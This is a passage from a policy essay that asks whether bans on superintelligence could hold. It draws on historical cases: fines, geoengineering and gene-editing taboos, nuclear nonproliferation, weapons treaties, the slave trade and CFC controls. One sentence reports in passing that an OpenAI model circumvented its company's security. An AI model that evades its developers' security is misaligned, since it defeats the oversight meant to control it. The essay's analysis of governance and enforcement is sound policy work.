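A penalty can even weaken a norm that already works. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay if they came late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for arriving at least ten minutes late. They cancelled it at the start of week 17.

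| Late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and couldn't choose between them. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher until the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Or they may have feared some unknown consequence, such as losing their place, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Either could apply to AI companies. A small fixed fine for exceeding a limit on training could make a breach seem like an ordinary business expense, and companies would also learn from it how little they had to fear.

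The finding doesn't show that fines generally backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to work. Later survey experiments, which asked people to imagine being late for day care or filing a tax return, found that fines reduced bad behaviour and did little to displace social motives. When a French city fined late parents, lateness did not rise as it had in Haifa. The city set higher fines for longer delays and higher incomes, explained the burden on staff, and could exclude children as a last resort.

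In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, Ostrom (2000) suggested that rules imposed from outside and weakly monitored may be the worst arrangement, because they discourage people from developing their own norms yet give cheats a good chance of escaping punishment. In her field research on fisheries, forests and irrigation, few long-lasting systems relied on trust alone. In most, the users chose their own monitors and punished serious offences more heavily than minor ones. Such penalties can strengthen a norm, because people who will cooperate only if others do have less reason to fear being cheated. This is a reason to involve AI developers in writing the rules, though they could then write rules that suit themselves.

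### Technologies that people held back

The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases in which people gave up a valuable technology because of harms that would fall mainly on others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
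| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Public opposition and political decisions |
| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers, for covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total | Ethics boards |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates of what society could have gained from less warming, cheaper and cleaner power, and vaccines that arrived more than a month sooner, not of what any company or government could have kept. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this distinction the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A vaccine maker, for example, would have captured little of the value of ending the pandemic early, whereas AI companies expect to capture much more of the value they create.

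Norms also explain some cases better than others. The clearest example is geoengineering, where scientists treated even research as taboo. But the taboo depended heavily on a few prestigious people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years. The absence of full-scale geoengineering is less surprising, because the damage from warming is not yet very great and countries can still wait.

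Regulation and cost were the main restraints on nuclear power. Safety oversight made American plants about ten times as expensive to build, and because builders completed fewer plants, they had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper. Norms contributed indirectly, through the protests that led to the safety rules and by making it unthinkable for a company to ignore those rules. Norms also varied by country, so France went on building plants when Italy would not.

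Ethics boards have authority over medical trials, and their incentives favour caution. People blame a board when a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but seldom when its delay leads to deaths elsewhere. Even so, the norm against deliberately infecting volunteers was never absolute, and researchers ran at least 60 such trials between 1970 and 2018.

AI Impacts expects norms to have some power over AI too, but sees several difficulties. A taboo on a topic works best before many people have built careers on it. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, whereas a data centre training a model may look like one updating a search engine. A single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, whereas the risk from nuclear power grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, so restraint as successful as that on nuclear power might still be inadequate for AI.

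### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, so that children pass the changes on to their descendants. Most scientists considered it unacceptable to use in pregnancy when the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that his team had helped a couple have gene-edited babies. He had edited the embryos to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. In 2024 its science ministry banned all clinical research on heritable editing, as Wei (2024) reported in *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*.

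The norm may have stopped many other scientists, even though it failed to stop him. The Stanford professor Henry Greely said in the Financial Times' *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026) that hundreds or even thousands of scientists could have done the same experiment. If 1,000 could have and only one team did, the norm and the law together had a very low failure rate. Low demand probably helped, since parents can often avoid passing on a disease by testing IVF embryos before implantation. ISCT's *The likely future of heritable human genome editing* (2025) mentions this alternative when it asks whether editing is necessary.

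Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene editing embryos* (2025) reports that He Jiankui, after his release from prison, said the twins were healthy but declined to give details. He Jiankui has returned to research on human embryos, says he follows international rules, and predicts that "society will eventually accept it" (interview in Genetic Literacy Project's *Challenging bioethical taboos*, 2024). He evidently still doesn't think the goal was wrong, although prison may have changed how he pursues it.

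Many countries still ban heritable human genome editing. Medical Brief cites a survey that found more than 70 countries prohibiting it and none explicitly permitting it. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines appeared to make it an exception, but the head of its ethics council said they did not legalise the practice, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *South Africa Does Not Allow Heritable Human Genome Editing*. In November 2026 the University of the Witwatersrand reported on a national dialogue about whether South Africa should ever allow it. The norm may be weakening there, or South Africans may confirm it.

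The ban on heritable human gene editing still served its purpose after one breach, because the birth of edited twins didn't make it easier for anyone to edit the rest of humanity. With a ban on superintelligence, a single breach might be enough to defeat the purpose.

### Norms among AI developers

Frontier AI developers have no equivalent of the geneticists' rule, which forbids an act. In 2026, their companies mostly professed norms about how to do the work, such as monitoring models for dangerous behaviour, letting outsiders check, and slowing down if safeguards fall behind. A company can accept all of these norms and still race because it believes that it is the careful one and that the world is safer if it wins.

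The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that these norms have some force. OpenAI's delay is weaker evidence, because a company whose model has just circumvented its security has selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem. Anthropic delayed without such an incident, though Amodei had publicly argued for pacing and would have lost credibility by ignoring his own advice. If the company's lead was three months, a six-week delay put at most about half of that lead at risk.

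Refusing to build a model at all would be a harder test. Anthropic has said it would stop if it concluded that careful developers couldn't make AI safe, but the company would judge that for itself, with a great deal of money at stake. The employees who signed the statement on pacing risked less than they would have by refusing to work on the next model.

Sceptics can argue that competition removes anyone who refuses. Researchers who think the work is wrong leave or never apply, investors prefer faster companies, and people who don't share the norm end up in charge. The evolutionary models Ostrom reviewed partly support this. When players can't tell who is trustworthy, selfish players eventually replace the others. Bad experiences can also weaken norms. In one experiment she describes, 40% of 136 players preferred mutual cooperation to cheating a cooperative partner, even though cheating paid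 more. In another, only 19% of 72 players did, after 12 rounds in which many players' partners had let them down.

Resignations may also make secret projects less likely to be exposed. Suppose half of a project's 200 staff share the norm and each have a 2% chance of reporting a breach, while the others each have a 0.2% chance. The chance that at least one person reports it is 89%. If everyone who shares the norm resigns and is replaced by someone who doesn't, that chance falls to 33%. An engineer who stays and is willing to speak up could therefore do more to enforce a limit than one who leaves in protest, although staying also helps the company build the model.

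In the same models, trustworthy players survive in substantial numbers if others can recognise them even slightly better than by chance. Embedded evaluators might help people recognise careful companies, which customers, investors and recruits could then favour. But trustworthy players do well in the models because others choose to cooperate with them. A company that expected superintelligence to put it beyond others' control would have little use for a good reputation afterwards.

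Norms also tend to be local, as AI Impacts points out, although scientific communities can spread them across borders. China's punishment of He Jiankui shows that a government can enforce a norm that scientists abroad share, but Beijing had little to gain by protecting him. Either Beijing or Washington would have much more to gain by protecting a laboratory that it expected to produce a decisive military advantage.

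## Weapons programmes that were prevented and weapons programmes that were not

Governments wanted nuclear weapons far more than they wanted edited embryos, and in the early 1960s many experts thought that any country able to build the weapons would. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a history of nuclear forecasts, reports that Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make its own atomic weapons had yet resisted doing so. In 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 (*The President's News Conference*, March 21, 1963).

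| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, 1963 | Eight named countries might build weapons within a decade | China and Israel did; India and South Africa did later |
| Kennedy, 1963 | Ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 | Six by 1970 and seven by 1975, counting India's test of a device |
| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | 24 named countries might join by 1995 | Pakistan and South Africa did |
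| CIA, 1975 | Ten named countries had the potential and the incentive | Pakistan and South Africa built weapons |

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that these countries together had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

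Healey's rule was already doubtful when he wrote it. Beaton and a co-author estimated in 1962 that Canada could have built a bomb from 1957 onward, but Canada chose not to. Yusuf thinks the early forecasters paid too much attention to what countries could build and too little to what they wanted. Pelopidas argued in *Oracles of Proliferation* (2011) that American experts and officials shared a view of nuclear history that limited the policies they could imagine.

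Kennedy, however, was describing what might happen if talks on a nuclear test ban failed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed that August to ban all tests except those underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The low number of nuclear powers therefore doesn't prove that Kennedy was wrong about a world without such efforts.

Forecasters overestimated how many countries would build the bomb, but they also underestimated how soon the Soviet Union, a determined rival working in secret, would test one. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, an American intelligence report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, about four years too late.

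### How governments slowed the spread

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, which are accounts of their nuclear material and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

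Safeguards worked poorly when a country hid whole facilities. In the 1980s the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared sites while Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium elsewhere, and inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later gained broader rights of access, but only in countries that agreed to them.

A civilian nuclear industry can make a secret weapons programme easier to deter. A Belfer Center policy brief argues that countries with nuclear power are more exposed to spying and lose more from sanctions, which can cripple their energy programmes. Commercial AI could have a similar effect, since a government that broke an agreement would risk its country's ordinary AI business as well as its secret project.

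Supplier controls are a form of deterrence by denial. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sensitive sales. Controlling the trade was difficult even among allies, because France and West Germany wanted to sell nuclear technology to countries that worried US officials.

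Alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons, because a country under American protection had less need for its own bomb and could lose that protection by building one. Bell (2023) lists other methods the United States used, including sanctions, leverage over civilian nuclear energy, and deals to keep the arsenals of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan out of public view.

Governments sometimes used force to stop weapons programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Syria didn't rebuild its reactor, but Iraq put more effort into its secret enrichment programme after the 1981 attack, so bombing can make the next project harder to find.

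The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, although they were rivals. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of a book on American nonproliferation policy, Andrew Coe explains that if the United States had let its allies build bombs, the Soviet Union would have let its own allies do the same. Neither would have gained much over the other, and both would have lost influence. The United States and China might have the same reason to keep frontier AI from spreading to other countries, even if they couldn't agree to limit their own AI development.

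### Sanctions that nobody had to impose

Sanctions look ineffective if researchers count only the ones that governments imposed. The political scientist Nicholas Miller found that imposed sanctions stopped a nuclear programme already under way in 3 of 22 cases.

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that counts of how often imposed sanctions succeed leave out the countries that a threat deterred from starting a weapons programme. In a hypothetical group of 20 governments, each values a nuclear bomb at 50. Sixteen depend heavily on the United States and would lose 80 from sanctions, while the other four would lose only 10. If all 20 expect sanctions, the 16 never start. The other four start, and they continue after the United States imposes sanctions because they had already allowed for the loss. A study of imposed sanctions would find no successes in four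 attempts, although the threat had stopped 16 of the 20 countries.

This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases researchers can see differ from the ones they can't. But a researcher who counted every country without a bomb as a success could make any threat look effective. There would be the same four failures even if the other 16 countries had never wanted nuclear weapons.

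Miller therefore looked for a change after the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law and Washington began using sanctions regularly. If the threat worked, dependence on the United States should have discouraged nuclear programmes more after that change than before. Miller tested this with statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset on American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

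The results supported the argument. Since the late 1970s, the countries pursuing nuclear weapons have been inward-looking, with little to lose from American sanctions. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile from around the time of the study, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple had done so since.

Other things changed in the same period. In *Roundtable XI-9*, Julia Macdonald points out that the exporters' group also dates from the mid-1970s. Matthew Fuhrmann notes that Miller's results hold after controlling for membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but adds that the treaty's existence may have affected every country, including non-members. With only about a dozen programmes to explain, statistics can't separate these influences very well. The study is good evidence that threats deterred some countries, but it can't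 show how many.

Even a threat written into law depends on the government's willingness to carry it out. The United States imposed sanctions on Pakistan in the late 1970s. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it gave nonproliferation a lower priority because it needed Pakistan's help, and Pakistan went on to build nuclear weapons.

### Taiwan and North Korea

Taiwan had a strong reason to want nuclear weapons because China, which claims the island, tested its first bomb in 1964. Taiwan began a secret programme a few years later. It bought a research reactor from Canada similar to the one India used, and worked on ways to extract plutonium from the spent fuel.

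When the United States discovered Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme, it threatened to end the nuclear cooperation on which Taiwan's power stations depended. In 1976 Taiwan promised not to extract plutonium. American officials found more suspicious work the next year and forced Taiwan to cut the programme back further. In 1987 Taiwan began building another plutonium facility. Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States in January 1988 and revealed the work. The United States then made Taiwan shut down its research reactor.

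Miller concluded in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Taiwan and South Korea had both started their programmes before Congress passed its sanctions laws, and South Korea gave up a French plutonium plant in 1976 under similar American pressure. But Miller's argument doesn't fully explain why Taiwan tried again in the 1980s. Macdonald suggests that even in the earlier period Taiwan may have believed the threats but thought it could hide its progress, or feared that Washington would abandon it regardless.

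Suppose Taiwan valued a bomb at 100 and the loss of American support at -300. If discovery also stopped the project, a 25% chance of detection would have been enough to deter it. Taiwan tried anyway, perhaps because it thought the chance of being caught was lower. An informant inside the institute made the real chance much higher, but he had no deterrent effect because Taiwan didn't know about him.

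North Korea shows what can happen when detection isn't followed by an effective response. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't let in inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. The inspectors' samples soon suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. An effective response was difficult because the United States had little trade with North Korea to cut off, China didn't want its neighbour to collapse, and a military strike could have led North Korea to shell Seoul.

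In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. During the eight years the freeze lasted, North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium, and the United States and its partners fell far behind schedule on the reactors. The deal collapsed after Washington accused North Korea in 2002 of cheating. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

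Millar, Lopez and colleagues found in *From Crisis to Opportunity* (2020) that nearly three decades of sanctions had achieved only limited success, which came when Washington combined them with economic and political incentives. Miller (2019) recommended giving countries prompt and meaningful sanctions relief when they accept a deal.

If a bomb was worth 100 units to North Korea and sanctions did it 20 units of harm, even certain detection would not have deterred it, because it still had the bomb after being discovered. An eight-year freeze on plutonium would nevertheless count as a success for anyone who wanted an eight-year pause.

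### Countries that didn't want the bomb

Many of the countries on the forecasters' lists may never have needed deterring. In his 1963 memorandum, McNamara rated the motivation to build nuclear weapons as high only in France and China, somewhat lower in Israel, Egypt and West Germany, and low or unclear in the others. In *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, Miller (2024) acknowledges that other researchers emphasise domestic politics, leaders' ideas and the fear of attack.

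A serious objection to using the nuclear record as evidence about superintelligence is that a penalty that discouraged mildly interested governments might not deter one that expected permanent military dominance. Taiwan and South Korea are better evidence than Canada because their governments wanted the bomb enough to start developing it. But they wanted it for protection, which an ally could provide instead, and the United States can't offer China a similar substitute for superintelligence.

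Demand for nuclear weapons also depends partly on policy. A country may not want a bomb because an ally has guaranteed its security or because its neighbours have accepted inspections. This makes it hard to separate low demand from successful nonproliferation policy.

A norm may have made nuclear weapons less attractive too. No country has used one in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a "nuclear taboo", a widespread belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain why the Soviet Union accepted failure in Afghanistan without using them, since its opponents there had none. But nuclear weapons may also have been of little use against scattered guerrillas, and Moscow had other reasons to avoid an international outcry.

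The nuclear taboo forbids use much more clearly than possession. It makes the bomb less useful for conquest but leaves its value as a deterrent. Hunter Ash argued that building superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. If so, a norm against use alone would come too late.

The restraints on nuclear weapons may be weakening. Miller thinks sanctions are becoming less effective as countries learn to protect their economies from them and lose trust in American promises. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, the third in a row to fail. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found continuing divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses. Miller still considers a surge of new nuclear powers less likely than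 many analysts suggest, partly because similar warnings have been wrong before.

### One treaty without inspectors and one with them

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

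The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. It expanded its weapons programme under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Detailed evidence from inside the programme reached the West only in 1989, when the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. Britain and the United States responded mainly with private pressure, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

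Without inspections, the United States also could not prove that President Richard Nixon had ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, later said he had believed the programme was continuing in secret. He visited the old American sites in December 1991, concluded that they had closed, and emigrated the next year. Earlier visits might not have changed the Kremlin's policy, but they could have removed one of its justifications.

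The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects military sites and civilian chemical plants. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors checked their destruction. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline.

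Syria hadn't joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its forces killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus in August 2013. It joined that autumn under the threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors soon found gaps in its declaration. Syrian forces dropped chlorine on towns in 2014 and used sarin again in Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The United States responded to the 2017 attack with missile strikes on a Syrian air base, and it struck more sites with Britain and France after another attack in 2018. Russia, an ally of Syria, vetoed action by the Security Council. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

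The chemical treaty did better than the biological one, but inspections can't explain the whole difference. The chemical treaty began after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow already wanted to reduce their stocks. Chemical weapons are also of limited use against a well-equipped army. Thousands of tonnes of them are harder to hide than a few vials of bacteria, which a laboratory can grow into a large supply. The best-known violator of the biological treaty, the Soviet Union, was a superpower that nobody could safely bomb, while Syria, the best-known violator of the chemical treaty, was a weak state with a powerful ally.

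Inspections can give countries enough confidence to destroy weapons they have declared, but they are less effective against a government that hides some of its stock and expects to survive the penalty. A power to inspect also deters cheating only if other governments are willing to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site on another member's territory, but no member has ever requested one.

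### Time, penalties and the leading powers

The next table compares the main cases. Most of the times are approximate because nobody knows exactly when a secret programme began.

| Case | Prize | How others found out | Time from breach to discovery | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's second attempt | Protection from China | Informant | 1 year | Threatened loss of American support | Prevention |
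| Iraq's nuclear programme | Regional power | Inspections after a lost war | 9 years | Sanctions and forced disarmament | Prevention, after a war fought for other reasons |
| North Korea's nuclear programme | Survival of the regime | Inspectors' samples, then intelligence | 3 years for plutonium, at least 4 for enrichment | Sanctions | Delay, then failure |
| Soviet biological weapons | An extra weapon for a major war | Anthrax outbreak, then a defector | 4 years to strong suspicion, 14 to inside evidence | Private pressure | Failure for at least 17 years |
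| Syria's chemical weapons after 2013 | Advantage in a civil war | Inspectors, samples and witnesses | Months for chlorine, more than 3 years for sarin | Missile strikes, sanctions and lost voting rights | Most of the stock destroyed, but attacks continued |

Detection took more than a year in most of these cases, whereas the response window in Gan's model of an AI agreement starts at 12 months and shrinks. Slow detection could still leave time to stop a nuclear programme because building a bomb took many years. An AI agreement would need much faster detection than in these cases, or a limit on chips that made a breakout take longer.

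The nuclear cases have a more basic weakness as a guide to the United States and China, because nonproliferation mainly restrained weaker countries while the superpowers kept their weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, with inspections and punishments that no country could veto. Washington would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, while Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. That failure is strong evidence for the impossibility argument, because the two leading powers couldn't agree on enforcement even though both saw the danger.

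The United States and the Soviet Union did better at arms control later, once both had large arsenals. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty led them to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles under inspection. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Soviet Union had two missiles that looked identical from the outside, but the treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz say there is no comparable physical test for whether an AI system is dangerous, though inspectors can at least count chips.

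The missile treaty kept a class of weapons out of both arsenals for roughly two decades. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Under these treaties, each side could survive some cheating by the other, because a few hidden missiles wouldn't have been enough to destroy its nuclear forces. Rivals in AI could tolerate less cheating if a small secret lead could grow into a decisive one.

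## Profitable trades that were banned

Arms treaties mainly restrain governments, but a ban on a profitable trade also has to restrain businesses. Like the company in the expected-reward argument, many businesses will break a rule if they expect to gain. Governments have tried to end the Atlantic slave trade, the production of ozone-destroying chemicals, excessive whaling and the sale of alcohol. People cheated on a large scale in all four cases, but the bans on the slave trade and ozone-destroying chemicals eventually succeeded almost completely.

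### The Atlantic slave trade

In 1807 the British Parliament banned British subjects from the slave trade, although Britain had much to lose. British ships had carried 52% of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies, which relied on slave labour, produced 55% of the world's sugar. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that the campaign against the trade cost Britain an average of about 1.8% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives. The navy, courts and diplomats accounted for only 0.05 percentage points of the 1.8%, and most of the rest was business that Britain gave up. Its competitors went on importing enslaved Africans, and Britain's share of world sugar production fell to 15% by 1850.

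Anyone who thinks restraint is impossible would expect a country that stops alone to lose ground as Britain did, but not to persist for 60 years. Britain persisted partly because of domestic politics. Many of the campaigners were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who believed that God would punish the nation for slavery. From the 1830s they had enough votes to decide close elections. Some politicians tried to end the expensive naval patrols. Gwee and Tan studied the votes on these attempts and found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main reason for supporting the patrols, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Voters who had internalized a norm therefore made their government pay to enforce it abroad. But Kaufmann and Pape found no other modern case of a country paying so much for a moral cause, and losing the sugar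 trade never left Britain defenseless against a rival.

The slave trade continued for decades mainly because slavers could change flags. In peacetime, the Royal Navy couldn't lawfully stop a foreign merchant ship unless that ship's government had agreed to searches. Britain sought treaties that would let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships and would set up joint courts to try the crews. It also wanted the courts to condemn ships that were clearly equipped for slaving, even if no captives were on board. Slavers responded by switching to flags that were still safe, often the American one. France agreed to searches in 1831, but British seizures caused so much resentment there that the two countries suspended the agreement in 1845.

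Suppose slave ships are divided equally among the flags of ten countries, nine of those countries allow searches, and patrols catch half of the ships they may search. The patrols catch 45% of all slave ships if owners can't change flags, but none if owners can freely switch to the tenth country's flag.

From 1811 to 1850, ships still carried an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic each decade, compared with about 771,000 in the 1790s. Britain increased its squadron off West Africa from fewer than 10 ships before 1835 to about 30 from 1844, yet slave exports from the region rose to more than 78,000 a year in the late 1840s. Britain had added to the demand for enslaved labor in 1846 by ending its extra duties on foreign sugar, which encouraged Brazil and Cuba to produce more.

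The slave trade ended when the importing countries closed their markets. France freed the slaves in its colonies in 1848. Brazil had agreed in 1826 to stop the trade, but enforced the ban only in 1850, after British warships entered its harbours and burned slave ships. The United States agreed to searches of ships in 1862, and Cuba banned imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with about 80% of the reduction in the trade. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* is more cautious, and concludes from the campaign that governments should use force sparingly.

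Britain could also use force much more easily against Brazil than against a stronger country. It backed down in 1841 and again in 1858 when the United States objected to its methods. Neither the United States nor China could coerce the other as Britain coerced Brazil.

An AI developer could also move to a country outside an agreement. But it would have to rent or install tens of thousands of chips there, which takes longer than registering a ship under another country's flag and is harder to hide.

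### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and insulating foam. These chemicals destroy high-altitude ozone, which protects people from radiation that causes skin cancer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol set out to eliminate CFCs. Every country eventually ratified it (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026).

Each country might have preferred to let others bear the cost of switching to safer chemicals. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains how the Montreal Protocol changed that incentive. It banned members from trading CFCs and products containing them with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose markets. From 1990 it also compensated poorer countries for the cost of complying, and rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion for this by July 2007.

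A trade ban becomes more powerful as more countries join. Suppose there are 100 countries of equal size, and staying out saves a country 10 but costs it 0.2 in lost trade for each country that has joined. With 20 members, a country that stays out loses only 4, so it does better to stay out, but with 80 members it would lose 16 and does better to join. The tipping point is 50 members, and a payment of 4 to each new member would lower it to 30. The trade ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and the payments make it easier to reach the equilibrium in which every country joins.

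Members never had to impose the trade ban. Barrett thinks the threat was credible because carrying it out would have helped members by keeping CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. A threat to refuse AI chips to a country that rejected an agreement would be less credible, because the suppliers would lose a large customer.

Barrett contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, whose penalty deterred nobody because the offending country had to impose it on itself. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to make an extra cut of 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a looser limit for that period as a condition of joining, or miss the limit again and carry the penalty forward. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30% above its target.

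Barrett acknowledges that conditions for the Montreal Protocol were unusually favourable. Replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market as it closed the old one. AI companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause, but nothing similar would replace the profits they expect from superintelligence.

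### The CFC-11 breach

The Montreal Protocol required factories to stop making CFC-11, a chemical used in foam, by 2010. Old foam would keep leaking it, but total emissions should have fallen every year. Instead, they began to rise in 2013. Scientists noticed that the amount in the atmosphere was falling by about 0.5% a year instead of 0.8%, and they reported the unexplained emissions in 2018.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced about 40% to 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded growing spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, while readings from stations outside Asia were consistent with falling emissions, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019). The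 rest of the rise was harder to locate because few regions have stations close enough downwind.

The global figures in the next table come from *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), and the figures for eastern China come from *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021).

| | Global emissions (tonnes a year) | Emissions from eastern China (tonnes a year) |
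|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 54,000 (2002–2012) | 7,200 (2008–2012) |
| During the rise | 67,000 (2014–2016) | About 15,000 (2014–2017) |
| After the fall | 52,000 (2019) | 5,000 (2019) |

Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that the Chinese government cracked down on illegal production after the discovery. But publicity may not explain the whole decline. Park and colleagues found that emissions of two related chemicals fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already falling in 2017 or 2018.

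Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the breach released between 120,000 and 440,000 extra tonnes by 2019 and will delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide. The public report came about five years after the rise began, but the harm built up slowly enough for governments to stop most of it. Five years would be far too long for the AI agreement in Gan's model.

Monitors of an AI agreement would also lack two things that helped here. CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, so scientists can detect it from another country without anyone's permission, but a training run leaves no comparable trace. The offenders also appear to have been private producers whom the Chinese government was willing to shut down, whereas a government would have little interest in exposing its own secret AI project.

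The ozone treaty still has weak points. It lets factories make CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals, and *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* found signs that unreported production linked to this use is growing. Permitted production can hide violations, and permitted AI research might do the same. Down To Earth reports new research warning that emissions from chemical ingredients, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization also warned that the ability to track the recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). That November, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA (2026), still considered the long-term recovery on track.

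### Soviet whaling

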